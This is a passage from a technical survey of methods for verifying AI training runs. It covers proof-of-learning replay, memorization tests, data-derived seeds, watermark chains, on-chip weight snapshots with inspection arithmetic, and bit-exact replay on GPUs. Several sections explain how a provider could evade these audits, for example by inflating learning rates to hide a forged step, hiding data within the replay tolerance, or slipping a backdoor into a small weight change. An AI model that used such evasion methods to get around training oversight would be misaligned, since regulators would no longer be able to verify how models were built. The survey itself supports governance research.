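5. It replays the Q segments that moved furthest in each pass, using the recorded batches. It accepts the record if every replay ends within a distance δ of the recorded weights.

The signature and timestamp effectively commit the provider to the whole run. The provider can keep the data set private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the recorded hashes prevent it from inventing suitable data later. But the provider must give the verifier every saved set of weights, while in a selective disclosure scheme it would open only a few.

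Jia and colleagues replay the largest movements to catch a forgery that random checks would probably miss. The thief briefly trains a new network from random starting weights, jumps to the stolen weights, and trains those for one more pass. Every step in the combined record is genuine except the jump. Their test runs had 200 passes of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all, so a verifier who replays 200 random steps has a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. Replaying the largest step of each pass takes the same work and finds the jump every time, because it was far larger than any genuine step in their experiments.

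Like a pseudorandom trigger, this rule selects segments by a function of the recorded weights, but unlike the trigger, it lets the provider steer the outcome. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows Q could raise the learning rate for Q genuine steps in every pass, so that those steps fill the top of the ranking and the false one is not audited. They suggest a larger Q, some additional random replays, and regular checks of the model's accuracy, which very large steps would probably damage. Ranking by size therefore works best as an addition to a random sample.

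A thief could also try to construct a record backwards, starting from the stolen weights and solving for the weights that would have led to them. In Jia and colleagues' tests, this took much more computation than training, and the starting weights they reached failed the statistical test. They conjecture, but could not prove, that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training.

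### How close a replay has to come

The tolerance δ must be large enough to accept honest replays and small enough to reject unrelated weights. The lower limit is the largest error in an honest replay. Jia and colleagues find the upper limit by independently training two networks of the same design and measuring the distance between them, which they call the reference distance.

They measured both on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with a standard set of 50,000 training images. When they replayed one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1% of the reference distance. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the error was 95.5%. Rounding differences had grown until the repeated network was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. A software setting that forces deterministic calculation reduced this error to 57%, but it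 slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The setting did not reduce the error on ResNet-50, a larger network.

A verifier therefore can't judge a whole run by comparing its final checkpoint with that of a second run. Short segments keep the error small, and even with one checkpoint per pass through the training data, the error stayed well below the reference distance.

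A single δ for the whole run still leaves a gap. Weights usually move less towards the end of training, when the provider lowers the learning rate. If a segment moves less than δ, the provider can skip it, submit the starting weights again as the end, and pass the replay. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure that closes this gap, which they take from a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. It divides the replay error by the distance that the segment covered:

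error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's weights at the end, and the double bars stand for distance. The denominator is the average of the provider's claimed distance and the verifier's distance. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. If the provider skipped the segment and resubmitted the starting weights, the error is 200%, the highest possible value, however little the weights should have moved. If the provider stopped halfway along a straight path, the error is about 67%.

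Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if this error stays below a threshold with high probability over the random effects of the hardware. The verifier can choose a threshold by running the same segment several times and measuring how much the results differ. A relative threshold of 2% would still let a provider shift a segment's final weights in any direction by about 2% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a small, well-chosen change to the weights might insert a backdoor.

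### What the record costs

A run of E passes with S steps each produces ES/k checkpoints. Replaying Q segments per pass repeats a share Qk/S of the training. Jia and colleagues also give a formula for the share of the data set that the verifier needs to see, 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. For their test runs, with one replayed segment per pass, the formulas give these figures:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints to store | Training replayed | Data set disclosed |
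|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 2.6% | 99% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 10% | nearly all |
| 390 | 200 | 100% | all |

Jia and colleagues point out that many developers already save their weights once per pass, so a record at that interval needs no extra storage. But each pass is then a single segment, so replaying one segment per pass repeats the entire run. To use less compute, a verifier has to ask for many more checkpoints or leave some passes unchecked. Saving the weights at half precision, which the paper recommends, halves the storage at any interval.

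The last column shows that a small amount of replay can reveal most of the data. An image classifier is trained on every image hundreds of times, so replaying a few batches from each pass soon covers the whole set. When a language model is trained on its data only once, the verifier sees only the share of the data that it replays.

### From distances back to commitments

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recount in *PoLO* that other researchers soon found ways to forge training records that passed the original test, and that this led to calls for stronger checks, including commitments to the weights. Jia and colleagues had considered hashing the weights in a Merkle tree to save storage, but decided against it because tiny rounding errors in a verifier's recomputed checkpoint produce a completely different hash. Deng and colleagues raise the same objection to a later design in which the verifier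 hashes its own replayed weights.

The objection applies only if the verifier hashes the result of the replay. The verifier can instead hash the checkpoint that the provider discloses, check that the hash matches the commitment exactly, and then measure how far the replayed weights are from that checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two checks this way. The provider can't replace a committed checkpoint, and an honest provider doesn't fail because of rounding. But this loses the storage saving that Jia and colleagues hoped for, because the provider has to keep the original weights of any checkpoint it may have to open.

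### Proving which data produced the model

Jia and colleagues wanted to know whether someone had done the work of training a model. The problem that Choi and colleagues call proof-of-training-data is to verify which data went into it. This involves a more capable opponent, because a company hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more computation on the false record than it used on the training. A protocol that only makes forgery take as much computation as training doesn't stop such a company.

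In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the provider hands over a transcript with the data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints. The verifier must then establish that the checkpoints came from the declared data and that the provider could not find a second data set that also leads to the same final weights. Without the second condition, a provider could train on one data set and then construct a genuine-looking history for another. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of security. They assume that the verifier keeps the provider's secrets and that the provider is a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to escape detection.

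### A memorization test for every checkpoint

Replaying is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a sign of training that takes less work to check. They found one in the way language models briefly memorize what they have just seen. For a data item d and weights W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average error on validation data − error on d

Validation data are examples that the provider keeps out of training. A high value means the model performs unusually well on d compared with text it has never trained on. The value is typically highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that contained d, then fades as training continues. The effect is even clearer in the increase from one checkpoint to the next.

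Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Pythia, had released the exact order of the training data. The effect appeared in all four models and was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the verifier could no longer detect it reliably from a small sample of the data in the smallest Pythia model, though it was still clear in the billion-weight model.

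If a provider makes up a checkpoint, the model shows no fresh memorization of the data that supposedly produced it. Choi and colleagues faked checkpoints by training GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and filling in the later ones with weighted averages of that checkpoint and the final weights. They could choose the averages so that the loss curve looked normal, but the memorization test still exposed the false checkpoints using 1% of the data. In another forgery, they joined two separate GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights moved unusually far at the join, and the model's memorization of all earlier data ended there.

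The test can also put an upper bound on how much data the provider skipped. The verifier finds the 10% of validation items whose memorization value rose least in a segment. If the model trained on the declared data, far fewer than 10% of the declared items should have risen as little. Skipped items behave like validation data, so about 10% of them fall into this low range. If 5% of the declared items fall there, the provider skipped at most about half of them. Using 1% of the data, this bound reliably separated honest GPT-2 segments from those in which the provider had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the items. It was too loose to be useful on the smallest Pythia model. A high upper bound doesn't prove cheating, so the verifier should then replay the segment.

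Running these tests on every segment takes about 1.3% of the computation used for training. For each segment, the verifier calculates the error on 1% of the declared items at the checkpoints before and after it, and on equally large samples of validation data and of the whole training set. That makes four calculations on 1% of the data, each taking about a third of the computation needed to train on the same amount. The figure excludes replays, and replaying a single segment in the GPT-2 run would add 5.6%.

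The memorization test can't find data that the provider leaves out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know which items to test. Choi and colleagues added hidden data to one GPT-2 segment, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code. The memorization values of the declared data did not change noticeably, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and a replay exposed the addition in every case. Hidden data is the main danger for a government worried about undeclared training, so the memorization test can't replace replay, even though it takes less compute.

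It also requires the provider to disclose every checkpoint. In a scheme that opens only selected pairs, the verifier could run the memorization test on each pair, but it would then have everything it needs for a replay, which detects more kinds of cheating. The test would mainly help a verifier who lacks the hardware to replay large segments.

### Starting weights and data order from a hash of the data

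To prevent a second history for the same model, Choi and colleagues take away the provider's freedom to choose how training starts. The provider hashes every data item, combines the hashes with a number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The provider may freely choose the 32-bit number r, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public pseudorandom generator turns the seed s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. The provider holds out the last items in that order for validation. Anyone who has the hashes can recompute s and check the starting weights and the data order.

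This blocks two known forgeries. In one, the provider picks starting weights that look random but are close to the model it wants to reach. In the other, it designs training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. To design such an example, it has to know the weights at the step where the example is used. But changing even one bit of one example changes s, and with it the starting weights, the order of the examples and all later weights, so the example no longer matches the weights it was designed for.

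A verifier can use memorization values to check the declared order of the training data. It samples items from a declared segment and counts how many have values that rose by more than the median for the whole data set. If the declared order were false, about half would, and a count of 65 or more out of 100 would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The test only shows which segment an item belonged to, so the provider has to save at least two checkpoints per pass for the verifier to check the order.

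The provider can try about four billion values of r, and it can get more seeds by making any number of small edits to the data. But the forger needs a seed whose starting weights lead, after full training, to one particular set of final weights, so grinding helps much less here than in an audit with a public trigger at p = 1%, where almost every attempt succeeds.

The argument that such seeds are extremely rare is informal. Swapping the neurons within a layer changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer with 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings, and random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of them. If the orderings lie far apart, training from a random start will almost never end near the forger's target. Choi and colleagues do not establish which networks meet this condition. A model with a single linear layer does not, because it reaches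 nearly the same weights from any start.

### Randomness that shapes training and randomness that selects audits

A seed s derived from the data and a trigger derived from a committed checkpoint are both pseudorandom values computed from something the provider has fixed, but the provider may learn them at different times. It needs s before the first training step, because s determines the starting weights and the data order, and publishing s does no harm. It must not learn which segments the verifier will replay until it has committed to those segments. If s also determined the audited segments, the provider would know the whole list before training began, and the audit would be as weak as one with a fixed schedule.

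A training seed also isn't evidence that the provider followed it, so the verifier still has to check segments, which Choi and colleagues select separately from the seed. The verifier runs the tests that need little compute on every segment and marks those with suspicious results for replay. It then adds several segments at random, because if a provider hid data in every segment, the weights would move further in all of them and none would stand out. The verifier draws these random segments after the provider has handed over the full transcript, so the provider can't prepare for them.

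*PoLO*, the 2025 design by Deng and colleagues, comes closer to a trigger because it hashes the model's own weights during training. But it uses the result to decide what the provider must do next. The provider divides training into stages and hides a watermark in the weights at each stage, a pattern of bits that someone with the right key can read. The hash for stage x is

hₓ₋₁ = H(Wₓ₋₁, x, μ, id)

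where Wₓ₋₁ stands for weights from the previous stage, μ is a secret number from the verifier, and id identifies the provider. The hash determines the new watermark, its key and its position in the network. The provider then trains until enough of the watermark's bits are readable, adds some noise to other weights to protect the training data, and starts the next stage. To check a stage, the verifier asks for the weights before and after it, recalculates the watermark from the first set, and looks for it in the second. It also measures the model's accuracy on a public test set.

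The verifier never sees the training data, and Deng and colleagues report that checking takes 1.5% to 10% as much work as in earlier methods. They tested the design on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model, and estimated that forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times as much work as producing an honest one. These figures apply to proving who trained and owns the model. A correct watermark shows that whoever produced the weights had the previous stage and embedded the watermark. It doesn't show which data they trained on, so a provider could add forbidden data to any stage and still embed the right watermark.

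*PoLO* also lets the verifier choose which stages the provider has to open, instead of deriving them from the chain of hashes. The verifier can pick any stage and work backwards. A scheme could use both kinds of randomness, with one value shaping the next stage and a separate value, unknown to the provider, determining whether that stage is audited.

### Limits and later results

Choi and colleagues list several attacks that their tests would miss. A provider can add a modest amount of data to a few segments without leaving a clear trace, so the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The provider might also disguise a large change in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports. If it adds some data and omits other data, the total amount of training looks normal and the unusual movement in the weights is hidden, although the test for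 skipped data may then flag the segment. Choi and colleagues expected others to find further attacks and presented the protocol as a first proposal.

The seed also requires the provider to have its training data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives scores for them and trains on the results, so the data don't exist in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this among the gaps in the protocol. As a partial solution for data that arrive in large batches, Choi and colleagues suggest deriving a new seed from each batch and continuing with the resulting order. Each batch has to be large enough that the provider can't search through the possible orders. Commitments published during training also stop the provider from inventing a history after the run, even if nobody knew the data beforehand.

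Nguyen and colleagues (2026) support replay as the decisive test. They also use statistical checks, but found that these alone can't show that anyone actually computed the submitted run. When replaying a segment, they measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during that segment, much like Choi and colleagues.

Xia and colleagues trace their method of checking suspicious steps first to Jia and colleagues' 2021 protocol, in which the verifier has all the saved weights and can measure for itself how much they change. Xia and colleagues keep most states sealed, so their auditor has to rank steps using the provider's reports. In a test on a model with seven billion weights, a random audit caught a false report. When the audit budget is small, rounding in their formula can assign every replay to the steps that look most suspicious, so the audit can't select a falsified step whose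 reported figures look ordinary.

The same group reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. If a provider and verifier can do this, they can set the tolerance to zero, which stops the provider from using it to hide a small change to the weights.

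## Shavit's chip snapshots: hashing weights at random moments

In the schemes described so far, the provider makes the commitments and decides which training runs to report, so an unreported run leaves nothing to audit. Shavit's 2023 proposal for governments has the training chips make the commitments instead. The chips stop at random moments, hash the weights they hold and store the hash for an inspector, whether or not the provider has declared the run.

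### What the chip does

A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so the provider splits the weights into shards of millions or billions of values each and spreads them over many chips. Every chip updates its shard after each training step, so its memory always contains a current piece of the model. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, takes a snapshot of the shard as follows.

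1. At every clock cycle, the firmware interrupts the chip with a very small probability.
2. It freezes the chip briefly and copies the shard ω to storage that the provider controls.
3. It computes the hash h = H(ω) with a public hash function.
4. It either writes h to a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can change, or signs h with the chip's private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

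The verifier gets the hash and the provider keeps the weights. The hash is unsalted, so anyone who obtained it could test whether the chip was holding part of a publicly available model.

The firmware makes a fresh random decision at every clock cycle, so the provider can't use earlier snapshots to predict the next one. If snapshots followed a schedule, the provider could load harmless weights just before each one and put the real ones back afterwards. At an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the expected wait for a chip's next snapshot is always ten days, even immediately after a snapshot. In a run on a thousand chips, one of them takes a snapshot about every 14 minutes.

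Shavit puts the snapshot trigger inside the chip because a central server's signal would have to pass through the provider's equipment, and the provider could swap the weights before letting it through. A central server would allow fewer snapshots, which matters because one frozen chip can hold up all the others in a synchronized run.

However, the provider owns the chip and would like to install firmware that takes no snapshots. To prevent this, the chip must reject firmware without the chipmaker's signature, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that take snapshots. The chip must also reject older signed versions and prove well before an inspection which version it is running. Otherwise the provider could install the right firmware the day before the inspector arrives. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

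Training programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware can't always copy the same region. It could log the region that the provider names as holding the weights, along with the compiled program, so that the verifier can check the claim later. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could approve each program before it runs.

The second problem is that the same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, the verifier has to exempt some chips, and the guarantee covers only the chips the provider lets it monitor.

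### From a logged hash to a tested history

After the verifier draws a chip at random from the provider's stock, an inspector visits the data centre, or the provider sends the server to a neutral site. The inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which also shows that the provider hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

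The provider must now account for each hash h by producing the stored shard ω, and the verifier confirms that H(ω) = h. The verifier can learn little about the run from this shard alone, since it doesn't know the other shards or even how many there are. But the shard is extremely specific to the run. Even if every value were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, and the provider's settings and data lead almost exactly to this one.

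The provider must therefore supply a matching training transcript, which contains the settings and random seed (M), the batches in order (D) and the checkpoints saved along the way (W). The verifier replays the training from an earlier full checkpoint in the transcript up to the snapshot. It needs a full checkpoint because a snapshot contains only some of the weights and none of the optimizer's averages, which isn't enough to resume training. It then checks that the part of the replayed weights corresponding to the shard lies within a tolerance ε of ω. The verifier also replays other segments to test the earlier history. Shavit would run these checks on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trust, so that the provider's data stay private.

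If the transcript passes, the verifier can use it to check whether the provider followed the rule in question, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on certain data. The provider needs a transcript for every sampled snapshot, even one from a tiny experiment, because the verifier can't tell from a shard how large the run was. A provider that refuses to cooperate gives the verifier reason to suspect it, and the loss of many chips at once would prompt an investigation.

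### Proof-of-training-transcript

The verifier still has to confirm that the transcript is the original and not one fabricated to fit the snapshot. Shavit calls this problem proof-of-training-transcript. A solution consists of two protocols, one for how the provider trains and reports and one for how the verifier checks. The verifier's protocol has to finish within time J and accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.

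It also has to resist forgery. No method that runs in less than time F may produce a substantially different transcript that the verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. "Substantially different" means that the forger has added or removed at least a set number of data items, or changed the settings by at least a set distance. The verifier therefore catches such a forgery with probability at least δ₂, which must be close to 1 for a strong guarantee.

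Proof-of-learning is an easier problem than Shavit's because it only has to stop a thief who doesn't have the training record. In Shavit's problem, the forger is the provider, which has the complete true transcript and can alter it instead of inventing one. The provider may also use twice the original computation to hide a forbidden run. Shavit proposed no protocol with a proof of security, and Choi and colleagues' later tests don't have one either.

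Because its transcript has to match only a shard, the forger could also describe a different network that contains ω. Shavit argues informally that this doesn't help much, because the layers around the shard determine the signals it receives during training. The invented layers would need a believable history of their own that produces the right signals at every step.

The verifier has an advantage too, because the provider must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. But a secret test may lose some value once a provider has failed it, since the failure can reveal what the verifier looks for.

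### Committing to data and settings before training

The provider could give a simple false history by claiming that ω was part of the random starting weights and that no training had taken place. It could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended, to stay below a limit on run size. Shavit blocks both by requiring every run to start from weights that a public pseudorandom generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them. Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the data.

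A stricter rule would require the provider to commit to its settings and training batches at the start. The chip's firmware would log a hash of them, proving that the commitment came before any later snapshot.

A provider that trains on forbidden data may want to show the verifier an innocent data set instead. Without an earlier commitment, it can wait until it knows ω, then search for innocent data that appear to lead to ω. With the commitment, it has to name the innocent data before training, when it knows neither what ω will be nor when the chip will record it. Training on the innocent data would lead to different weights, so the replay would fail. Committing to a hundred innocent data sets wouldn't help, because none of them leads to ω. With a public audit trigger, by contrast, extra attempts give the provider more chances to escape selection.

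The provider can still make changes within the tolerance ε. Shavit also points out that the rule, like a seed derived from the data, is hard to apply to reinforcement learning.

### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the verifier needs to inspect only enough chips to find one. In each monitoring period it must inspect at least s chips, where

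s = [log(1 − κ) / log(1 − x)] · Tₘ/T

x = (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- κ is the detection confidence, the chance of finding at least one relevant snapshot. Shavit writes p for it, but p already stands for the audit rate here.
- H is the size of run that counts as large, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).
- a is the number of operations one chip performs per day.
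- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the provider owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

A run of size H that lasts T days needs at least H/aT chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part in it with probability H/aTC. The chip has taken at least one snapshot during a monitoring period with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying these probabilities gives x, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. All n inspections miss with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, just as an audit misses all m falsified segments with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The first factor in the formula for s is the number of inspections needed over the whole run, and multiplying by Tₘ/T spreads them evenly over the monitoring periods.

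Shavit applies this to several language models, including projected successors of Chinchilla, a model from 2022. The projection for a model with 280 billion weights takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day, so the run takes about 114,600 chip-days. For a provider with 100,000 chips, a monitoring period of 30 days and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the calculation is:

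```
chips used in a one-year run    114,600 / 365       = 314
share of the provider's chips   314 / 100,000       = 0.314%
chance of a snapshot            1 − e^(−0.1 × 30)   = 95.0%
chance per inspection (x)       0.314% × 95.0%      = 0.298%
inspections for 90% confidence  log 0.1 / log(1−x)  = 771
```

The run lasts a year, so the verifier has to inspect 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but the published figure of 771 follows only if T is a year and 30 days is the monitoring period. If both were 30 days, the result would be about 758.

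The table gives Shavit's results for other runs with the same snapshot rate and detection confidence.

| Training run | Operations | H100 chips for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
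| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | not possible with so few chips | 58 |

Large runs are easy to find because they occupy a large share of the chips. A run the size of GPT-3's needs only ten chips for a year, and finding one of them among 100,000 takes an unreasonable number of inspections. The Chinchilla-280B run is close to 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

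Shavit assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that catching a run of that size anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Treating all the world's chips as one stock also covers the case where several companies each lend a few chips to a shared run.

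These figures apply to a run that continues to 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations isn't incriminating, because the provider could have stopped there legally. To be 90% confident of catching a run that only just reaches 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the verifier has to halve H in the formula, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,540 a year.

The provider gains little by changing the number of chips. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to include one of them, but the verifier has more monitoring periods to find one. Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%, even when the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the expected number of snapshots stays the same but they are spread over more chips.

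The transcript test is the weaker step, because the formula assumes that every relevant snapshot exposes the provider. If the test caught only half of forgeries, a 90% detection confidence would mean a 45% chance of catching the violation. Inspecting more chips might not help much, since the provider could answer every snapshot from the run with the same forged transcript.

### Trusting the chip or trusting the commitment

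A trigger computed from committed weights works on ordinary chips. Its security depends on the hash function, on a key that the provider doesn't know, and on someone who accepts only one commitment per epoch. Shavit's trigger needs no such key, but the verifier must trust a chip in the provider's possession, including its source of randomness, firmware and private key, as well as the companies that designed and built it.

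Shavit accepts that a provider with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. The proposal relies on the fact that an attack would probably leave damage that an inspector could find later. Ansari likewise argues that the hardware needs to reveal tampering, not make it impossible. A state laboratory can open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would cost too much. Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

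In return for this trust, the verifier can learn about undeclared runs, because a chip snapshot records the weights in memory whether or not the provider has reported them. If an inspector finds a hash from a secret run, the provider has to disclose the run, forge a transcript or refuse to answer. A trigger computed from weights, by contrast, can select only from the commitments that the provider submits. Similarly, Shavit points out that companies couldn't prove they had no other models by voluntarily publishing hashes of their training transcripts.

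Chip snapshots work only for chips the verifier knows about. Shavit therefore wants an international directory that records each chip's owner from the factory onwards. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make sufficiently advanced chips, which would make production easier to monitor. The random inspections would also test whether the directory is correct. Consumer graphics cards, chips sold before the rules took effect and exempted chips would remain outside the system.

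*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into four questions: whether declared uses of chips are reported accurately, whether those uses follow the rules, whether known data centres have undeclared uses, and whether there are hidden data centres. A trigger computed from weights helps with the first question and provides evidence on the second. Snapshots also help with the third. The fourth depends on the directory and on intelligence work.

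Baker and colleagues argue that a provider will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is only as strong as the weakest of its four checks. A nearly perfect audit of declared runs therefore does little for a treaty if secret runs are easy, though it may be all that a client who has paid for one fine-tuned model needs.

An audit of declared runs can still help to find undeclared ones if the verifier knows how much computation the provider's chips could have done. The verifier adds up the computation used by the declared runs it has checked and sees whether enough capacity is left for a forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that this is difficult because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that officially takes 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵.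 A provider that falsely claims to have repeated calculations could hide another run half as large as the declared one.

### How close the hardware is

Reviews of the proposal agree that it needs substantial development. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of logging weights on chips as "medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary technical advances within a year. They expect design and deployment to take one to five years. They also rate proof-of-training-transcript "medium" and expect it to take one to three years, but consider it unclear whether it can resist a determined forger. Provably random starting weights get a "high" rating, with less than a year of work, and so do the registries of training transcripts and chip owners that Shavit's system needs.

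Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. I would treat them as best-case figures, especially since it is hardest to predict how long securing the chips will take. Baker and colleagues describe "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" for verification built into chips. They note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, and consider the current and next generation of AI chips unlikely to be robust.

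In April 2026, Ansari classed weight snapshots and proof-of-training-transcript as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Some of the parts already exist, such as the H100's check of its firmware signature. But Nvidia designed the H100's security features for customers who share cloud hardware, and they don't protect the chip from physical attack by its owner. For a related mechanism that counts operations on the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it.

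A separate device might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip in a sealed enclosure and can save snapshots of the chip's memory. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use, although their table lists two to five years for such mechanisms in general. The verifier would have to trust the added processor and its enclosure.

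## Optimistic verifiable training and Verde: making replay exact

Shavit's transcript test, like most of the replays described so far, accepts results within a tolerance, because two machines rarely produce identical weights even when both run the same training correctly. A provider can hide a small change within that tolerance. Researchers have since tried to eliminate the tolerance by making the provider's and verifier's results match bit for bit.

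### Why honest runs drift apart

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so almost every addition ends with rounding. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers:

```
(65504 + −65504) + 1   =   0 + 1            =   1
65504 + (−65504 + 1)   =   65504 + −65504   =   0
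```

The exact sum in the second pair of brackets is −65503. Numbers of that size are 32 apart in the 16-bit format, so the computer rounds the sum back to −65504 and the 1 disappears.

Most large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each long sum among many parallel threads, and different GPUs split it differently. Badash and colleagues found that, when multiplying small matrices, Nvidia's Ampere chips add sixteen products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit of the intermediate result. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that software libraries also choose between several kernels (small GPU programs) according to the hardware and the shape of the data. A single kernel gives the same output every time, so a run can often repeat exactly on one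 type of GPU and still differ on another.

Sharing a random seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers either. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, gave five types of GPU the same seed. The lists of random numbers matched up to 40,960 entries. Beyond that length, one older type produced different numbers, and at 69,633 entries a second type did too.

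Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences grow. In tests by Jia and colleagues, a repeated run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated network would be. Srivastava and colleagues measured a much smaller drift: models trained on different GPUs ended 1.1 units apart, compared with 133 for models that saw the data in a different order. The size of the drift depends on the model and the length of the run, but even the smallest difference changes the hash of the weights.

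Another of their examples shows this. They add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the total to 16 bits:

```
(10.02 + 13.1628…) + 0.2   →   0100110111011001   (23.390625)
(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628…   →   0100110111011000   (23.375)
```

Only the last bit differs, but changing one input bit changes about half of the 256 output bits of a hash function such as SHA-256. If this number were one weight among a billion, the two models would behave almost identically, but their commitments would look unrelated.

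### Copying the provider's rounding choices

Srivastava and colleagues consider a client that suspects its provider and asks a verifier to repeat the whole training run. They call the approach optimistic because the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it. If the verifier reaches different weights, an outside judge has to decide who is wrong, which is possible only if two honest runs produce exactly the same weights.

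Rounding differences start in the last digits, so the provider computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds the extra ones away. In the experiments, the provider computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 after every layer, when calculating both the network's output and the gradients.

This removes most differences, but not all. In the example above, the exact total is 23.382813, which is very close to the midpoint between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so a tiny difference in the 32-bit total determines whether it rounds up or down. A training step rounds many millions of values, and a few usually fall that close to a midpoint.

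The provider therefore logs its rounding choices as "up", "down" or "ignore", and the verifier copies them. "Ignore" is for values very close to a number the 32-bit format can represent. One GPU's result may be just below that number and another's just above it, so both round to the same number from opposite sides. A verifier that copied the provider's direction would then get a neighbouring number instead. To prevent this, the provider logs a direction only if rounding moves the value by more than a threshold. The method works as long as two GPUs' results for the same operation differ by less than twice this threshold and by less than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. Srivastava and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing operations on real GPUs, so they have no guarantee for untested ones.

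The experiments trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch for 100 passes over 50,000 images, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. With the logs, every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types produced identical weights throughout training, but with rounding alone the runs diverged. The resources used per training step were as follows.

| | ResNet-50 (23 million weights) | GPT-2 (117 million weights) |
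|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
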